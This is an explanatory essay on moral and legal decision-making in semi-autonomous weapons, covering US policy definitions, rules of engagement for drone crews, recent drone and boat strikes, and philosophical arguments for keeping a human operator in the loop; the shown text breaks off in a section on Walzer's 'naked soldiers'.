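# Moral decision-making in semi-autonomous weapons and the case for keeping a human operator in the loop

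## What is a semi-autonomous weapon, and what does its operator decide?

A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, attacks only targets a human operator has selected. It may do much of the remaining work itself, such as searching an area, following a moving vehicle, timing the shot and steering into the target. Homing missiles have worked this way for decades, and many small armed drones now do too. An autonomous weapon also selects its own targets after someone has activated it.

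Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed that step since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026). The US government does not support a ban, and argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. In November 2026 the countries at the talks agreed only to open a path towards an international agreement, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

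A person still chooses what a semi-autonomous weapon attacks, so these weapons seem to avoid the problem of leaving that choice to a machine. Defenders of this arrangement argue that killing requires a moral judgement about whether a particular attack is right in the circumstances, including whether to hold fire when the rules permit an attack. Sceptics reply that people judge badly in war and a machine might do better, that a person could make the decision long before the attack, or that the operator's approval is often a formality. Assessing these arguments requires knowing what the operator actually does.

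### Three categories and a loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role rather than by how advanced the machine is.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...", where "engage" means attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and attacks targets without further input, but the operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

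A semi-autonomous weapon can find a vehicle, identify it as a possible tank, draw the operator's attention to it, choose when to fire and home in on it, provided the operator keeps the decision to select that target. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify, even though the operator may have no further say after launch, if the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, and examining the hardware is not always enough to determine it.

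A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN talks drew a similar line when explaining a draft agreement, saying that a system can still count as autonomous if a person names only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the directive doesn't specify whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

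Academics more often speak of a decision-making loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack, a human *on* the loop can watch and stop attacks, and a human *out of* the loop has no part after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons respectively. The first match is inexact, because an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks makes one selection, but ten strikes may follow.

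Not everyone uses the words this way. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the international relations scholar Christian Enemark pointed out that the British government reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". That definition seems to exclude every weapon that existed then, which made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to give an assurance that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons.

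The American definitions may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

### Who does what in an attack

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from first sighting to aftermath. In plain words, the six steps in American doctrine are to find something, identify it, keep track of it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. The table shows who usually does each step for four kinds of weapon, though practice varies between armed forces and between versions of the same weapon.

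| Step | Reaper (large remotely piloted aircraft) | Loitering munition, operator-piloted type | Small drone that homes in on a marked target | Defensive gun or missile battery, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew and intelligence analysts, through cameras and other sources | Operator, or scouts who pass on a location | Pilot, or the crew of another drone | Radar |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Operator | Pilot, sometimes with recognition software | Software, from speed and direction |
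| Track | Sensor operator, with software that helps hold the camera steady | Operator, then software | Software, once the pilot has marked the target | Radar and software |
| Decide | Crew, with a commander's clearance | Operator | Pilot or team commander | A person beforehand, by switching on the mode; the operator can still stop it |
| Strike | Pilot fires; sensor operator holds a laser on the target | Operator steers until the final dive | Software steers | Machine fires |
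| Assess | Crew and analysts | Usually another drone, since the munition has destroyed itself | Usually another drone | Radar and operator |

People perform nearly all of the Reaper's morally important functions. Enemark has no serious concern about software handling an armed drone's take-off, landing and navigation, because the "critical" functions are selecting the target and firing at it. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not cover a laser-guided missile fired from a Reaper, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example. A Reaper firing such a missile is therefore, strictly speaking, less than a semi-autonomous weapon, though its crew faces the operator's choice in its simplest form.

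A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before it dives into a target. The table describes something like the earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which, according to Just Security, human operators largely piloted until the final dive. Anduril's Altius, by contrast, can reportedly carry out the whole mission without help, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts a person back in the loop. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, doesn't need an operator to approve each target. It flies over a set area for a set time, and when it detects an enemy radar signal, it crashes into the source. Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

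It is uncertain how much further anyone has gone. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest. A few pages later, they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is probably that the V2U attempts the whole sequence and that outsiders do not know how well it performs.

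The third column of the table covers the small drones that now do much of the killing in Ukraine. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each quadcopter could then correct its path if the radio link failed, pick out and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. The word "operator" can mislead because a single strike by a first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its onboard camera) involves three to six people, according to CSIS. The team has a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The person who marks the target may not be the one who decided to strike it.

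Defensive batteries are the clearest contrast. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, shoots down missiles that approach a ship too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A person can switch the system off, but according to *Warfare*, a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". In automatic mode, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon with a supervisor. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 directive, describes missile defences as in broad and accepted use by dozens of militaries. The directive exempts supervised systems of this kind from its extra senior review, but only when they defend against sudden or massed attacks and select objects, not people, as targets.

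### Three judgements inside one decision

The law of war places three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. They appear most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts these basic duties.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians may be targeted only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Both are the attacker's forecasts, so the outcome does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. *Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and warn them where circumstances allow. The attacker must also cancel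 or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. That duty continues after the decision to attack, which is one reason it matters whether anyone can still call a weapon off.

If a drone's camera shows a man on a motorcycle with something long across his back, the operator may have to judge three separate things.

One question the operator decides is what an object is, such as whether it is a rifle or a spade. This is a question of fact. A good sensor may identify the object better than the human eye, and somebody could in principle check the answer afterwards.

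The operator must then decide whether an attack would be lawful, and the presence of a rifle is not enough to settle that. Enemark argues that detecting a rifle-shaped object is different from judging who is carrying it and why. The man could be a fighter, or a herder guarding his animals. If he is a fighter, there may be other people on the road, and the operator or a superior must weigh their lives against the military value of killing him. Enemark also notes that there is no common unit for comparing the two. The law provides a test, but a person with ordinary foresight has to apply it to a case that nobody described in advance.

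Suppose the man is a fighter and the road is empty. The law of war permits a force to attack him but seldom requires it, so whether to kill him is still an open question. He may be riding home and pose no threat today. Soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy whom the rules allowed them to kill, and Enemark counts this compassion as a moral good that would be lost if machines made the decision. An operator under orders may have much less freedom than the law allows.

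Different people can make the three judgements. An analyst may identify the man, and a commander, with a lawyer's advice, may settle the legal question before the operator receives the target. Software may also have done some of this work. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers all these arrangements. An operator who taps a box that software has drawn around the motorcyclist has selected a target, whether or not the operator considered any of the three questions. However, the Pentagon separately requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

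### Where the weapon ends

In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the usual view of the drone or missile as the weapon is out of date. They say the important selection increasingly happens in software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to weapons and determines when to strike. Ukraine's Delta system already links drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports in a single picture. Because the directive's test concerns who selects and engages targets, whatever the system is made of, Bondar and Mande would apply it to "any agent", including a program that commands munitions from elsewhere.

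Their reasoning about the test is sound, but it is less clear how far the new boundary should reach. They also write that the directive would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include a program that only sorts reports for an analyst. The software they describe does not yet select and engage targets without an operator in the loop, though they write that it "soon" will. Just Security favors an update over an overhaul, but concedes that autonomy may come to be spread across a network of connected platforms, which would strain any policy that considers one weapon at a time.

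The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), from the UN's expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". This wording does not seem to require the parts to share a casing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a civil society bulletin on the Geneva talks, reports that the chair's team had added "functionally" and replaced "user" with "operator".

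The second change matters because who the operator is depends on what the weapon includes. The American directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A program might compare drone video with intercepted radio signals, pick out a building as a command post and send the coordinates to the nearest crew with a loitering munition. The crew enters them and launches. If the weapon is only the munition, the crew members are its operators and the weapon is semi-autonomous, since it will hit only the coordinates they entered.

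If the weapon is the program and the munition together, the program selected the target before the crew heard of the building. The operator is then the officer at headquarters who approved the program's choice. If no officer approved it, the system is arguably autonomous, even with half a dozen people handling the drone. The crew could refuse to launch, but they would have little basis for doing so, because they have seen only the target's coordinates.

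## How do rules of engagement apply to drones?

A crew that receives only coordinates must still follow rules of engagement, which are orders from a state or commander about when, where and against whom its forces may use force. Each side writes its own rules, usually keeps them secret and can change them overnight, unlike the law of war, which is public and binds both sides. A soldier can break the rules of engagement without breaking the law, for instance by firing at an enemy tank across a border when the government has prohibited cross-border fire.

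### Where the rules come from

Drafters of rules of engagement must combine law, policy and military need. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) says a government may make its rules stricter than the law but not more permissive. A commander might, for example, ban any attack likely to hurt children, even if the harm would not be legally excessive. Military need tends to favour looser rules, since a force may fail at its task if its rules are too tight. Lawyers cannot draft the rules alone. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, requires them to learn about weapons and missions, and requires the officers who run operations to learn the law.

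The four Sanremo drafters, from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces, wrote a menu of numbered rules that any country can adapt. For example, the options for protecting a force's own property are to allow no force, non-deadly force or deadly force. If a force's rules leave out a subject, commanders must assume they have no authority to act on it, beyond defending themselves and their units. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another guide for national and multinational forces.

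By contrast, the American Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form, let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone senior has restricted it or reserved the authority to approve it. An American commander may therefore generally use a drone in a new way that the rules don't mention, while a commander under Sanremo-style rules has to ask first. The released text dates from 2005. According to *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), a report on hostile intent, a revision was already due then, so the wording now in force may differ.

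The US rules of engagement allow troops to attack people because of their conduct or their membership in a group. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of force, that obstructs a US mission. Senior authorities can also declare a whole group hostile, and troops may then attack its members without waiting for a threat.

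No list of actions settles what counts as hostile intent. Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention, and mention signs such as aiming a weapon or ignoring a warning. But like the American rules, they leave the conclusion to the judgement of whoever is there, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to write the rules into software.

*Positive identification* is the degree of certainty about a target that the rules demand before an attack. American rules for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Rules can also dictate how a target is identified. Under the Sanremo menu, a commander can insist on visual identification, require a combination of methods such as thermal images and intercepted signals, or forbid the use of information from a particular source. The drafters' note counts binoculars, telescopes and periscopes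 as "visual" but lists thermal and electro-optical images as separate methods. On a strict reading, a drone crew that sees only through cameras could never identify a target visually, so a commander who wants to use Reapers would have to pick a different rule.

*Collateral damage estimation* is a method for predicting the harm that an attack will do to civilians and their property. The Department of Defense covers it in the same instruction as its no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Planners work out which people and buildings lie within range of the weapon's blast and fragments, then check whether a smaller warhead or a different angle would spare them. A court declaration by Manes (2010) made public 47 military briefing slides on the process, which the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a records request about drone killings. The estimate depends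 on the information planners have, so it leaves out civilians whom nobody has seen.

*Engagement authority* is the power to approve an attack. A senior commander can keep it for certain kinds of targets or delegate it to someone closer to the fighting. If estimated civilian harm is high, the decision usually goes further up the chain of command.

### One compound, two sets of rules

Suppose nobody is shooting, and a Reaper crew is following a man with a rifle when he walks into a walled compound where two children are playing in the yard.

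Under rules for planned attacks, the crew mostly establishes facts, such as whether the man on screen is still the same man, whether an object is a rifle, where the children are, and whether anyone else has gone indoors since surveillance began. The crew reports what it sees, including what it is unsure of.

The lawyer advises on whether the man with the rifle is a lawful target. He may be one because he belongs to a group declared hostile, or because he is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Carrying a rifle does not by itself make him a target. The lawyer also checks whether the compound is on a no-strike list and what the mission's rules allow when civilians are nearby. The commander with engagement authority, not the lawyer, approves the strike and is responsible for it.

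Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step checklist for this decision, and the order of the steps matters. By the sixth step, the commander knows that the attack would probably hurt the children and must check whether the rules of engagement permit any civilian harm. If they don't, the commander rejects the attack without weighing the children's lives against the man's military importance. If they do, the commander must look for another target that offers the same advantage at less risk, take all feasible precautions and give a warning where circumstances allow, before applying the legal test of whether the expected harm would be excessive.

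A Reaper can circle for many hours, so the obvious precaution is to wait for the man to come out. If the commander approves a strike anyway, the crew has to keep watching, because the attack must be reassessed if circumstances change. If a child runs towards the man, the crew will see it on screen before the commander hears about it.

The checklist ends with the words "attack permitted". None of its steps covers whether the force should kill a man the rules allow it to kill, so someone in the chain has to raise that question unprompted.

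Now suppose that an American patrol is 300 metres away, and the man climbs onto the roof and aims his rifle at it. The crew can then turn to the rules for self-defence, under which US forces at any level, from a private on the patrol upwards, may judge from the facts known at the time that an attack is imminent. The crew may have to decide within seconds whether it agrees with the patrol's account. There is probably no time to consult a lawyer, though lawyers contributed earlier, in training and in drafting the rules. The senior commander may learn of the strike afterwards.

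The word "proportionality" also concerns harm to civilians in a planned attack, but in self-defence, under the Department of Defense's rules, it means using the force needed to stop the threat decisively and no more. The drafters add that this "should not be confused with attempts to minimize collateral damage". Cole and colleagues write that special limits, such as a ban on attacks expected to hurt children, generally apply to planned attacks and not to self-defence.

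The children in the yard have lost a layer of protection, even though they have not moved. In an armed conflict, the law still protects them by forbidding excessive civilian harm, whatever the attacker calls the attack. After heavy fighting around Chora in Afghanistan in 2007, self-defence was among the justifications offered for Dutch and other coalition fire that had killed civilians. The question was still whether the expected harm had been excessive, and the eventual answer was that it had not.

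The difficult cases fall between these two versions. Say the man goes indoors with his rifle and the patrol is due to pass in an hour. Under the American rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A crew that wants to protect the patrol could therefore apply the self-defence rules without misreading them, and the stricter limits on planned attacks would no longer apply. US commanders described the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, as self-defence against an imminent threat.

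Some military lawyers think the structure itself is wrong. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, Gary Corn, then a US Army colonel, calls for recalibrating the self-defence provisions and starts from the public authority under which soldiers use force. That approach has some merit for drones. A soldier who shoots back at an attacker resembles any other person defending their life, but a Reaper crew that kills a man to protect strangers on another continent is acting for the state, which can attach conditions to how they use force.

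### Self-defence when the crew is in no danger

A pilot in Nevada cannot plead individual self-defence against a rifleman in Afghanistan. What remains is defence of other people or of the aircraft.

The American rules extend self-defence to "other US Military forces in the vicinity". This covers the patrol, provided that "vicinity" means near the aircraft rather than near the pilot. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend foreign troops or civilians. If the man on the roof aims at an allied police patrol, or at the children, the crew may fire in their defence only if one of them has already authorised US forces to protect those people.

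In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Herb Lin (2016), a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, asked whether the operator of an armed drone has the right to destroy an anti-aircraft radar that has locked on to the drone. If a pilot were on board, the crew might well have that right, even before a missile came. Lin said he had no opinion on the correct answer for drones.

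In a declared war the question would rarely come up, because the radar would belong to an enemy the crew could attack anyway. It matters in tense periods short of war, when self-defence is the only ground for firing. The wording of the American rules probably allows the operator to fire. An attack on a military aircraft looks like an attack on US forces even if no one is aboard, and shooting down a surveillance drone certainly obstructs its mission. Under the Sanremo menu, the answer would depend on which rule the drafters had chosen for property. Deadly force is easiest to justify there if losing the property would endanger lives, as it might if the drone were the only thing watching over a patrol.

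Governments have been more cautious than that wording would allow. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Naval Law Review (2021), lists four incidents between 2012 and 2019. Iran fired on American drones three times, and China seized an underwater drone in the South China Sea and later returned it. The United States did not immediately respond with force to any of them, even when Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a $176 million surveillance aircraft. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

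Stamper worries that drones make tempting targets because, in a phrase she quotes, they "have no mothers", and that sooner or later someone will misjudge the response to an attack on one. She is writing about when a state may resort to force, which is a separate question from what a pilot may do in the moment. But the risk of escalation is a good reason for a government to decide in advance what pilots may do.

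The American rules treat an unmanned aircraft differently from a manned one when it belongs to somebody else. Before US forces fire in self-defence at an object in the air, they should consider, among other factors, whether it is an aircraft or an unmanned vehicle. Presumably, shooting down a machine with nobody in it is easier to justify. If so, killing a radar crew to save an unmanned aircraft should be harder to justify than killing them to save a manned one.

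Rules of engagement allow leeway in self-defence partly because people under fire have little time and a great deal to lose. That may justify stricter rules when a drone's crew is safe. The military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn observes in *Ethics for Drone Operators* that drone crews can take the interests of outsiders into account at no extra risk to themselves, which infantry often cannot do. But a patrol that the drone is protecting is in as much danger as it would be with a crewed jet overhead, and a stricter rule for the drone would leave those soldiers worse protected.

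Olsthoorn thinks low risk to soldiers is a problem only when they obtain it at the expense of civilians. Some critics consider it dishonourable to kill without facing danger, but he replies that flying a crewed aircraft low to share the risk could put local people in more danger, only for the sake of honour.

The case for a stricter rule is therefore strongest when only the aircraft is at risk, and weak when soldiers on the ground are about to die. Between those extremes, the law is already somewhat stricter for drone crews. It requires *feasible* precautions, and a crew that can circle, zoom in and ask a colleague can feasibly check more than a soldier crouching behind a wall.

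### From "near certainty" to the boat strikes

American policy on drone strikes has at times been far stricter than the law. In 2013 President Obama issued guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, such as those in Yemen and Somalia. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. In the compound case, this standard would forbid the strike because two children are in the yard. The law would have allowed the commander to weigh their lives against the military gain.

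Because this was policy, each president could rewrite it. The first Trump administration loosened it in 2017 and gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes without the White House. President Biden restored much of the old standard in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had again eased the limits, leaving more decisions to commanders and widening the range of people they could target. That September, Hegseth told generals and admirals that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

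On 2 September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. The first strike, in the Caribbean, killed 11 people. The campaign had killed more than 100 by the end of the year, and it continued into 2026. Reaper drones reportedly carried out some of the strikes, alongside crewed aircraft.

The 2005 Standing Rules treated drug smuggling very differently. They limited the military to supporting law enforcement and allowed force only in self-defence, unless the Secretary of Defense directed otherwise. They also barred troops from using self-defence as a pretext for taking over police work. A speedboat carrying cocaine across the Caribbean does not meet the definition of a hostile act, and it is hard to see how it shows hostile intent.

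The administration relied on status instead. It designated several cartels as terrorist organisations and told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with them, which would make their members targets whether or not they threatened anyone. Many legal scholars and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, reject this. A Secretary of Defense can change the rules of engagement but cannot create an armed conflict by declaring one. If there is no armed conflict, the crews are criminal suspects, and the state may kill them only to prevent an imminent threat to life.

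Even if the administration is right about the conflict, somebody still has to identify the people on the boat. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a classified briefing in October 2025 that officials did not think they had to identify the individuals on board before striking, only to link the vessel to a designated group. Under that standard, the drone crew can confirm that this is the boat in the intelligence report but cannot tell a cartel member from a fisherman earning extra money.

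In the strike of 2 September, two men survived the first missile and were clinging to the wreckage when American forces attacked again and killed them, on the orders of Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation. Defenders of the second attack said that the wreck and any remaining cargo were still a lawful target and that the men might have resumed their trip. Critics said that the men were shipwrecked, and the law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. Under the Standing Rules, commanders are to rescue foreign nationals in distress at sea, as the US Navy did with two survivors of another strike that October.

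American service members must refuse an order they know is unlawful, or one that any person of ordinary sense would recognise as unlawful, which lawyers call *manifestly* unlawful. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example. If the critics have the facts right, the second attack on 2 September closely matched that example, and a crew watching two men hold on to a piece of hull would have been in a good position to recognise that the order was unlawful.

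An order to hit an intact boat is harder to refuse. Its lawfulness depends on whether an armed conflict exists and on intelligence the crew may never have seen. Government lawyers had also approved the campaign. Military courts presume that orders are lawful, so a pilot who refuses takes a serious personal risk on a disputed point of law. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a November 2025 video that they could refuse illegal orders, President Trump accused them of sedition. The duty to refuse is a safeguard against flagrant crimes, but it probably offers little protection when an order rests on a bad legal theory that has official approval.

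### Small drones in Ukraine

Outsiders know much less about the rules for the small drones that Ukraine and Russia fly in huge numbers. Neither army appears to have published its rules, and Cole and colleagues note that governments generally classify the rules for real operations.

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so the legal duties are clear enough. At the front, whether a pilot may attack a soldier depends mainly on the soldier's status and hardly at all on hostile intent. A Ukrainian pilot may attack a Russian soldier on sight, unless the soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. According to CSIS, a team's commander decides whether to engage, so even a crew of three has some form of engagement authority.

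Ukraine also awards its units points for hits they confirm on video, and the units can exchange the points for more drones. This gives a pilot who is free to spare a soldier a small material incentive to attack instead, although the points system is not itself a rule of engagement.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators in Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The operators could see through their cameras whom they were attacking, and the attacks would have been unlawful under any rules of engagement.

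### Rules or virtues?

People who train soldiers worry that a rule is of little use if the person applying it does not care what it is for. Kherson is an extreme example of this. Olsthoorn asks whether drone operators should learn mainly to follow rules or to develop *virtues*, meaning stable character traits that people acquire through practice.

One advantage of rules is that they can remove discretion nobody wants individual soldiers to have, such as whether to torture. A clear rule can also turn a dilemma into what Olsthoorn, following the ethicist Stephen Coleman, calls a test of integrity, in which the right course is clear but the soldier must resist pressure to do something else. Olsthoorn cites research by Michelle Schut which found that soldiers without guidelines for morally critical situations experienced more dilemmas and were more likely to suffer moral injury, the lasting distress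 of having done or witnessed something wrong.

But rules are inflexible, and Olsthoorn adds that they often fail when there are no witnesses. That objection seems weaker for Reaper crews than for infantry, since the aircraft records video and other people are often watching it too. He also objects that people who concentrate on following rules may stop noticing that their task is a moral one, and this applies fully to drones. A crew working through the compound checklist line by line could easily feel that "attack permitted" has answered every question.

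The traditional military virtues don't fit work in a control room well. Physical courage matters little there. Armies usually teach loyalty to colleagues, which can lead people to cover up a wrong. Olsthoorn considers replacing the traditional virtues with virtues of restraint such as wisdom, temperance and justice. He also considers keeping them but broadening their meaning, so that courage includes the moral courage to defy a group and loyalty includes loyalty to professional standards.

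Olsthoorn's best example comes from Peter Lee, who has studied Reaper crews. On her first day supervising a crew, an acting sergeant was watching a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else thought the object on the back seat was a parcel. She insisted it was a child, and she was right. Olsthoorn says she would have been just as courageous if it had been a parcel, though she might have found it harder to speak up the next time.

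A positive identification rule could have required that crew to resolve the doubt, but it could not have made anyone feel doubt or voice it to a room full of people who felt none. Olsthoorn suggests that drone crews may be under less peer pressure than other soldiers, but this story suggests otherwise, since the sergeant had to hold out against everyone else there. Olsthoorn wants operators to learn rules, virtues and attention to consequences, and to learn about the pressures that make decent people behave badly, such as stress, lack of sleep and the contempt of colleagues.

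The Department of Defense's rules have a somewhat different aim. Their drafters wanted clear rules and well-trained commanders "to avoid any hesitation" about using force. That makes sense for a patrol under fire, but the child on the motorbike lived because somebody hesitated.

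## Does a decision to kill need a human moral agent?

The sergeant who insisted that the parcel was a child was right. A machine with a good enough camera might also have identified the child, and social pressure from a room full of colleagues would not have affected it. If accuracy is all that matters, her story supports building better machines as much as it supports relying on braver sergeants.

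Some philosophers also raise *deontological* objections to autonomous weapons, which concern what people may do to one another, however well things turn out. Such objections would still count against using a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any human crew and killed fewer people overall. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins survey the main ones and add their own in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*.

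Most of these objections concern autonomous weapons, and few of the philosophers who make them say much about semi-autonomous ones. But a reason not to let a machine choose the target may also be a reason to have an operator. Some of the arguments require a person to judge every attack, while others require only that someone up the chain of command made a sensible decision, perhaps days earlier.

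### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two well-known objections to autonomous weapons in 2015. In one, they argue that these weapons cannot exercise moral judgement, because a machine could do so only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and nobody can. John Danaher (2015) explains in *Should we stop killer robots?* that they also assume whoever or whatever fights a war must be capable of such judgement, which they take from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

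One argument for requiring a human moral agent is that nobody can write a complete set of moral rules for a machine to follow. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who favoured rules, such as John Stuart Mill, thought people needed some latitude in applying them.

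The law of war offers some support. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities if their act is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots at armed men entering his house may be fighting for the insurgents or defending his family from looters. The drone video could look the same either way, so somebody has to work out what he is doing.

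The weaker premise is that a machine needs the rules written down. In 2015 it was natural to picture a robot following a programmer's explicit instructions. Danaher objected even then that machine learning might avoid the problem, because the machine infers patterns from large numbers of examples. This is now the normal way to build image recognition software and chatbots, so his objection is much stronger than when he made it. Nobody wrote out the rules by which a current chatbot discusses a moral dilemma. Its answers may still be bad, but the lack of a complete moral code does not prove they must be.

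Purves, Jenkins and Strawser correctly say that their claims, if true, hold for every future machine, but this is not a reason to believe the claims.

Even if the argument works, it requires human judgement only where the situation is too varied to describe in advance, as in the compound with the two children, so some attacks wouldn't need an operator. The philosopher Susanne Burri has replied that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner if a conscientious commander sends it only where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. A stretch of ocean that contains only enemy submarines might be such a place, and the commander's decision to send the weapon there could be enough.

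### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a soldier can go wrong in an attack by getting the facts wrong, carrying out a sound decision badly, or making a moral mistake. They concede that machines might do better on facts and execution. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier.

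Their answer is their other objection, which is about motives:

1. Anyone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. So when an autonomous weapon kills, it does not kill for the right reasons, even if it kills the right person.

To support the first premise, they describe two soldiers. One is a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists when his country goes to war with them, and he obeys every rule. The other is a sociopath who fights just as lawfully but is completely unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, although neither does anything forbidden. The machine resembles the sociopath. They say armies inevitably recruit a few sociopaths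 by accident, but a policy of sending large numbers of them to war would be much worse.

Real soldiers often have poor motives too. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the original argument, accept that the argument "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern for motives would favour replacing them with machines. Many soldiers probably act out of neither hatred nor justice but for more ordinary reasons, such as obeying orders. It is unclear whether obedience counts as a right reason.

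Another reply is that the commander can supply the reasons. Nobody objects that a bullet has no reasons for killing, because the soldier who fired it has them. Similarly, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to stop a column of tanks from shelling a town seems to have an excellent reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would say that the weapon, unlike a bullet, chooses whom to kill. The commander's reason explains why the column should be destroyed, but perhaps not why the weapon should kill one crew rather than another.

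The objection has an awkward consequence, which its defenders accept. It applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first selects its victims. They add that the first mine could still be better overall, since their objection is a serious reason that other considerations can outweigh. But an objection that counts against designing a mine to spare children probably shouldn't weigh very much.

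If the commander's reasons are enough, the argument supports requiring a human decision at some point, but not an operator for every attack. If the reasons must concern the particular victim, the argument does support an operator for every attack, but having an operator is not enough. A Ukrainian pilot who attacks a soldier only to earn points for the unit is fully in the loop, but the pilot's reasons do not concern that soldier.

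### The man in the bath

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and found they did not want to shoot. As The Past's *War Classics* recounts, the enemy might be bathing, lighting a cigarette or enjoying the spring sunshine. Walzer called these enemies naked soldiers, although only some were literally naked.

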